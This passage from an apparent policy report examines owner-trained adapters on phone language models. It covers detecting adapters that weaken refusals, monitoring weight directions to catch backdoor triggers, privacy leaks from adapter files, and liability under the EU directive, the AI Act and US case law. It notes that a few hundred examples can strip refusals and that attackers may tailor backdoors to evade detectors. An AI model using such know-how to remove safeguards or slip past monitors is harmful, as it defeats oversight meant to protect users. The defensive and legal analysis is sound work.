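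That would be easier for a platform maker than for a website that accepts adapters from anyone, because a phone with a built-in trainer could reject adapters made elsewhere. A bigger problem is that Paul made all the altered adapters on purpose. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals by accident is likely to leave a fainter trace, and the study did not look for it.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the same kind of directions to monitor a model while it runs. The method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, records how strongly ordinary prompts activate them, and flags prompts that fall outside the usual range. It was tested on backdoored models, which behave normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger. In nine setups, it caught 93% to 100% of the triggered prompts with a false alarm rate below 1%, without access to the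 training data.

A new phone would have no record of what is usual. The chance that the latest of n ordinary prompts sets a new high or low in any one direction is at most 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about

2t / n

A model with 28 layers has 1,120 directions, and guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 224,000 prompts in the worst case. Far fewer could be enough, but one owner might still take a long time to write enough prompts to set a reliable range. The phone could also use public conversations, as Zhong and Raghunathan did.

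Backdoors matter most when people install adapters made by strangers. An owner who wants harmful answers from their own phone needs a secret trigger only to get past a check. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) identified every backdoored adapter in their tests on three small models. However, they assumed the attacker had not tailored the attack to the detector, and people who know how a detector works may find ways around it.

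### Why an owner might want nobody to look

Business customers already train models on material they would not publish, and OpenAI advertises fine-tuning as a way to use "proprietary or sensitive data". Personal messages can be even more sensitive. A few hundred of them might mention a miscarriage, a debt, an affair or a plan to leave a violent husband. They also contain the secrets of people who never agreed to any training, and a journalist's messages could identify a source.

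A company can promise to be careful with such data. Microsoft says it protects what customers put into its AI systems the same way it protects their documents and email, and does not use it to train shared models. Many people would find that good enough, since they already keep their email with a large company. But a promise doesn't prevent a break-in or a court order, and the company could change its terms. The owner is less exposed to these risks if the messages never leave the phone.

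Screening could also be unfair to people whose lives involve the subjects it flags. Microsoft's data check stops a fine-tuning job if the training data contains violence, sexual content or self-harm above a set limit. That is reasonable for a company training a customer-service model. The same check applied to private messages might reject the data of a woman who had described an assault to her sister, or of a couple who flirt by text.

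Sending only the adapter would be more private than sending the messages, but it would still reveal something. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) studies how to identify, without generating any pictures, image adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. Its experiments used only harmless adapters. Given the weights of 957 of them, a classifier identified which of seven subjects each had learned, such as birds, faces or landscapes, with an AUC of 0.976. Language adapters may give away less, but a platform maker shouldn't assume that the file is anonymous. Much of the privacy would be lost if someone could tell from the file that a person had been writing about cancer.

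### Determined misusers

Suppose 1,000 determined misusers each make one harmful adapter, and the check catches 562 of them. If nine in ten of those caught switch to an open-weight model, the check prevents about 56 cases of misuse. It makes no difference in the 438 cases it misses. If misusers try repeatedly, it would prevent fewer than 56.

To prevent those cases, the platform maker would have to inspect everyone else's adapters too. That is hard to justify for a model that offers misusers nothing special, but would be much easier to justify if the closed model had a dangerous ability that no available open model had. Inspection might also help the police trace someone who had used an adapter for fraud, although a careful fraudster would avoid a service that kept records of adapters.

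### Ordinary owners

The phone itself could test each new adapter for accidental loss of refusals and repair or remove any that failed, so a warning wouldn't have to come from the platform maker.

Such a test could take about a quarter of an hour. With 330 harmful prompts and each answer stopped after 50 tokens, the phone would generate at most 16,500 tokens, and Android Authority measured Gemini Nano 4 Fast at 19 tokens per second. If harmful answers rose from 3% to 15%, there would be about 50 instead of 10, which would be easy to detect. A rise from 3% to 4% would add only about three and could easily be chance. The phone would also need a reliable way to judge the answers, and separate questions to detect flattery or bad health advice.

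The system could refuse to load any adapter that had not passed the test. *Beyond Training* argues that neither monitoring nor filtering is enough against people who fine-tune a model, and that it is better to verify which model is running. On a phone, the system could sign a short certificate confirming that this exact adapter had passed. The platform maker would receive at most a pass or a fail, which is all that Microsoft's cloud service keeps from its evaluations. With enough results, the platform maker could estimate, without seeing anyone's messages, how often models lose their refusals by accident.

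A local test would still miss problems its designers hadn't thought of, and a person inspecting the adapter might find them. An owner whose phone kept rejecting their adapters could choose to send one to the developer for help, if the phone first warned them that the file might reveal some of what they had written.

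## What a developer answers for when it ships a training tool

A platform maker may be liable for harm caused by a private adapter, even if it never sees the adapter. No court appears to have ruled on an adapter that a device's owner trained, so the likely answer has to come from contracts, legislation and cases about other products. Under most of these, the existence of open-weight models matters little compared with what a company designed, what it could foresee and how much control it kept.

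An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. In January 2027 a woman buys a new phone and turns on a setting that trains an adapter on her messages. As a side effect, the adapter weakens the model's refusals. A few weeks later she asks how many of a friend's sleeping pills she can safely take. The model as shipped would have declined and suggested a pharmacist, but the adapted one gives a dose. She takes it and spends a week in hospital.

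### What the terms can shift

Apple's terms limited what developers could use its toolkit for. Its October 2025 developer programme agreement defined an "Adapter" as an adapter that fine-tunes the model for a purpose allowed by Apple's acceptable-use rules (Apple, 2025). An adapter made to remove refusals probably fell outside that definition, so its maker would have had trouble claiming Apple's permission.

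The agreement also requires developers to follow the acceptable-use rules and "maintain reasonable guardrails" to support them. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* preserves an earlier version of the clause, which covered "the model" that apps reach through Apple's framework. By August 2026, Apple had changed this to "a model", and the framework now accepts models from other suppliers. A developer who replaces Apple's model with an open-weight one therefore seems to have the same duty.

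Such rules are closely connected to refusals. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many AI developers use post-training to make their models less likely to break the developer's own policy. For example, the risks Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid correspond to the uses its licence bans. Once an adapter has removed the refusals, the ban still applies, but it depends on the user's promise to follow it.

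Apple's agreement also requires developers to cover Apple's losses from claims about their apps, including claims by parents over harmful content and claims about financial scams. Apple supplies its software "as is", excludes liability for personal injury where the law allows, and caps what it owes a developer at $50, except where the law requires more for an injury. The agreement is not for the benefit of third parties, so someone harmed by an app probably could not sue its developer for breaking the promise about guardrails.

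In its fine-tuning guide, Microsoft also makes customers responsible for removing personal information from the training data and asks them to give end users clear guidance about the model. In its transparency note for Phi Silica, Microsoft tells app developers to search for ways people might misuse their product, name someone responsible for incidents and build a switch that turns the model off quickly.

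These terms can divide costs and tasks between two businesses, but they give less protection against a claim by an injured owner. With a private adapter there is also no app developer, so the platform maker can pass the cost only to its own customer. Apple's terms for its AI features make users responsible for obeying the law and allow Apple to suspend their access. Its device licence forbids users to modify its software, but that ban would hardly apply to the woman in hospital, since a built-in training feature would presumably come with permission to use it.

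### Defects and control under the EU directive

The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Each country has to write the directive into its own law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with drafts under way in twelve other countries. In a country that missed the deadline, courts would have to interpret the old law as consistently with the directive as they could.

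The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The woman's injury would qualify for compensation, as would a medically recognized psychological illness, but purely financial loss would not. So a person who lost their savings to a scam email written by an adapted model would probably have no claim under the directive, though they might have one under other national laws.

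The platform maker's best reply may be that the woman is complaining about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a reader had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The woman could respond that the fault was in the phone's software, which weakened its own safeguard and then generated the answer. No court has decided under the new rules whether a harmful answer from a language model counts as a software defect or only as information.

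If she gets past that objection, she has to show a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what she personally expected. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This seems to fit private adapters well. A warning on the settings screen would count in the company's favour, but it could not by itself make a defective product safe.

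Open-weight models are hard to fit into this test because neither the listed circumstances nor the listed defences include the availability of something equally dangerous. No rule excuses a product because a worse one exists, although one does say that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The list of circumstances is open-ended, so a platform maker could still argue that people who know how freely some models answer now expect less protection. That argument would be difficult for a company that advertises its phone's assistant as safe. The test also concerns what people are entitled to expect, which need not fall just because other products are bad.

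The company might also argue that the phone was safe when the woman bought it. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Parliament and Council removed that defence for defects caused by software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorizes the change, or if it can still supply software updates. A platform maker with a built-in training feature meets both conditions. It would have a better case if the owner had loaded an adapter made with somebody else's tool, because making a connection technically possible does not count as consent. But its ability to update the phone could still count against it.

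Whether the adapter is a "substantial modification" matters less than it may seem. Product safety rules may set their own threshold for this. If they don't, a change is substantial only if

- it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

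A company that planned for private adapters when it assessed the phone would have foreseen the change, so the first condition would fail. But the adapter would then be part of the phone's design, and the woman can challenge that design. If the company added the feature later without having foreseen it, the update might be a substantial modification, which would start a new ten-year period for bringing claims. Phones sold before the December deadline otherwise stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later update may bring an older product under the new ones.

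Proving her case may be the hardest part. She must show the defect, the harm and the link between them, and the best evidence is the adapter, a file on her own phone. A court can order either side to disclose necessary and proportionate evidence, so the company could ask for the adapter and perhaps the messages used to train it. She might then lose the privacy that made the feature attractive. If a system update had already deleted the adapter, she might have little evidence. The directive helps her somewhat. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, and she shows that it is likely, the court must presume it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. A stored result from a safety test on the phone could help either side.

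The company would also struggle to defend itself by saying it didn't know about the defect. It escapes liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect, but what the company knew is irrelevant. Researchers reported in 2023 that harmless training data can weaken refusals, and a phone could test for this. A court could still reduce the woman's compensation if it found her partly at fault for taking someone else's prescription.

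### Who provides a modified model under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, would not compensate her. It places duties on companies, and regulators enforce them. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give technical information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk. The law presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than a typical phone model needs.

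Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original figure is unknown, the modifier instead uses a third of the 10²³-operation general threshold for such models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

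A private adapter comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

counting every token the model processes in training. Suppose a phone's model has 3 billion weights and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. That is about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and a third of it is 6 × 10²². An adapter trained with five passes over 500 messages of 200 tokens each processes 500,000 tokens. This takes at most about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly one part in 6.7 million of the threshold. Even an owner who repeated the training every night for ten years would use less than a thousandth of it.

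The owner would also fall outside the Act's definition of a provider, which covers people who place models on the market or put them into service under their own name. An app developer might do that with an adapter, but would almost certainly stay under the computing threshold too. A few hundred examples can make a model stop refusing requests, so the computing power used is a poor guide to whether a model has lost its refusals. Someone could remove nearly all of a model's safeguards without taking on any of the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

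The platform maker remains the provider of its own model, if that model is large enough to count as general-purpose. The basic duties don't require the model to keep refusing harmful requests after a customer has trained it. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act dealt mainly with high-risk systems and their timetable, and did not change the one-third test. The test is only guidance, so the Commission could change it without new legislation, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

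### Design and warnings in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in some states also consider what an ordinary consumer would expect. The woman could propose several alternative designs: a test of each new adapter before the phone loads it, a correction to the weights, or a rule that sends health questions to the original model. She would need an expert to show that at least one works well enough on personal data, which researchers have not yet done.

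She could also claim that the company failed to warn her. Microsoft's guide for developers doesn't list the loss of refusals as a risk, and a notice to phone owners with the same omission would help her case. Even a better notice might not protect the company. Under the American Law Institute's influential summary of product liability law, a company should choose a reasonable safer design over a warning that would leave a significant risk. Under the same summary, a seller's disclaimer would not defeat a claim for injury from a new product.

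A court first has to accept that the phone's model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court ruled that the book's contents were not a product. The case of the woman who asked about sleeping pills looks uncomfortably similar.

A federal judge in Florida was more receptive to a claim about software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge treated the app as a product for her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component supplier, because she alleged that Google had played a substantial part in building its models into the app. The parties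 agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The decision was an early ruling by one trial judge and does not bind other courts. Still, a missing safety test or a faulty training feature sounds more like a defect in an app than an idea in a book.

American courts have also considered the argument that others in the industry are no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners lost their barges in a storm after failing to supply working radios, on which the crews would have received weather warnings. Few other owners supplied radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A platform maker could therefore cite open-weight models as evidence of normal practice, but that evidence would not decide the case by itself.

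The claim that the same harm would have happened anyway is stronger, though mainly when a court calculates damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy losing his balance on a bridge grabbed a badly placed power line and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court said that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death or been crippled, the company should pay much less. This is the substitution argument applied to one person, and it requires evidence about that person. It would not help the developer against the woman in hospital, because she had never thought of downloading a model.

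### Deliberate removal and open-weight publishers

Suppose a man deliberately trains an adapter to stop his phone's model from refusing, then asks the same question about sleeping pills and is hurt. His claim is much weaker than the woman's. In the EU a court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault, and in most American states his conduct would also count against him. Unlike the woman, he may have broken the product's terms. That would not automatically end his claim, but it would help the company show that he knew what he was doing.

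The result is less clear if the phone's owner harms somebody else. Under the EU directive, a third party's actions do not reduce a manufacturer's liability when the product was defective. The victim would need to show that a phone is defective because its owner can train away the refusals. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the European Parliament and Council give the examples of a distracted machine operator and a child. Deliberately collecting harmful examples to train on is quite different, even if a company could easily predict that some customers would do it. No court has decided which misuse of language models counts as foreseeable use.

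New York's cases on machine guards are a useful comparison. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for the altered design. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard, the court let the design claim continue because the manufacturer might have meant people to use the forklift without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn about removing a guard even when it is not liable for the design. An owner who breaks into the phone's software resembles the employer in *Robinson*, while a platform maker that supplies the training feature and lets it run on any data without a check is closer to the manufacturer in *Lopez*.

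Publishers of open-weight models may owe less than either. The EU directive does not cover free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, and putting such software on a public repository does not usually count as placing it on the market. A volunteer who uploads a model that does not refuse requests would therefore probably be exempt. A company that publishes a model as part of its business might not be, especially if it collects personal data in return. Not every downloadable model would count as open-source. The directive's preamble describes licences that leave anyone free to run, change and share the software, but Apple has released some models under a licence that allows only research use and requires people to label their modified versions.

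Some publishers impose hardly any conditions. A list by Stanford CRFM (2024) includes several models released without an acceptable-use policy, many of them under standard licences such as Apache 2.0. Because a publisher cannot update copies already downloaded, it can more easily argue that someone else was responsible for a later modification. A business that substantially modifies the model and then sells it counts as the manufacturer.

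A platform maker that points to open-weight models is therefore comparing itself with suppliers whose legal duties may be lighter than its own. It could reduce some of its legal risk by letting app developers bring an open model instead, as Apple now does, because the developer would then choose the model and answer for it under Apple's terms. But the phone's owner could end up with a model that has weaker safeguards than the one already on the phone.
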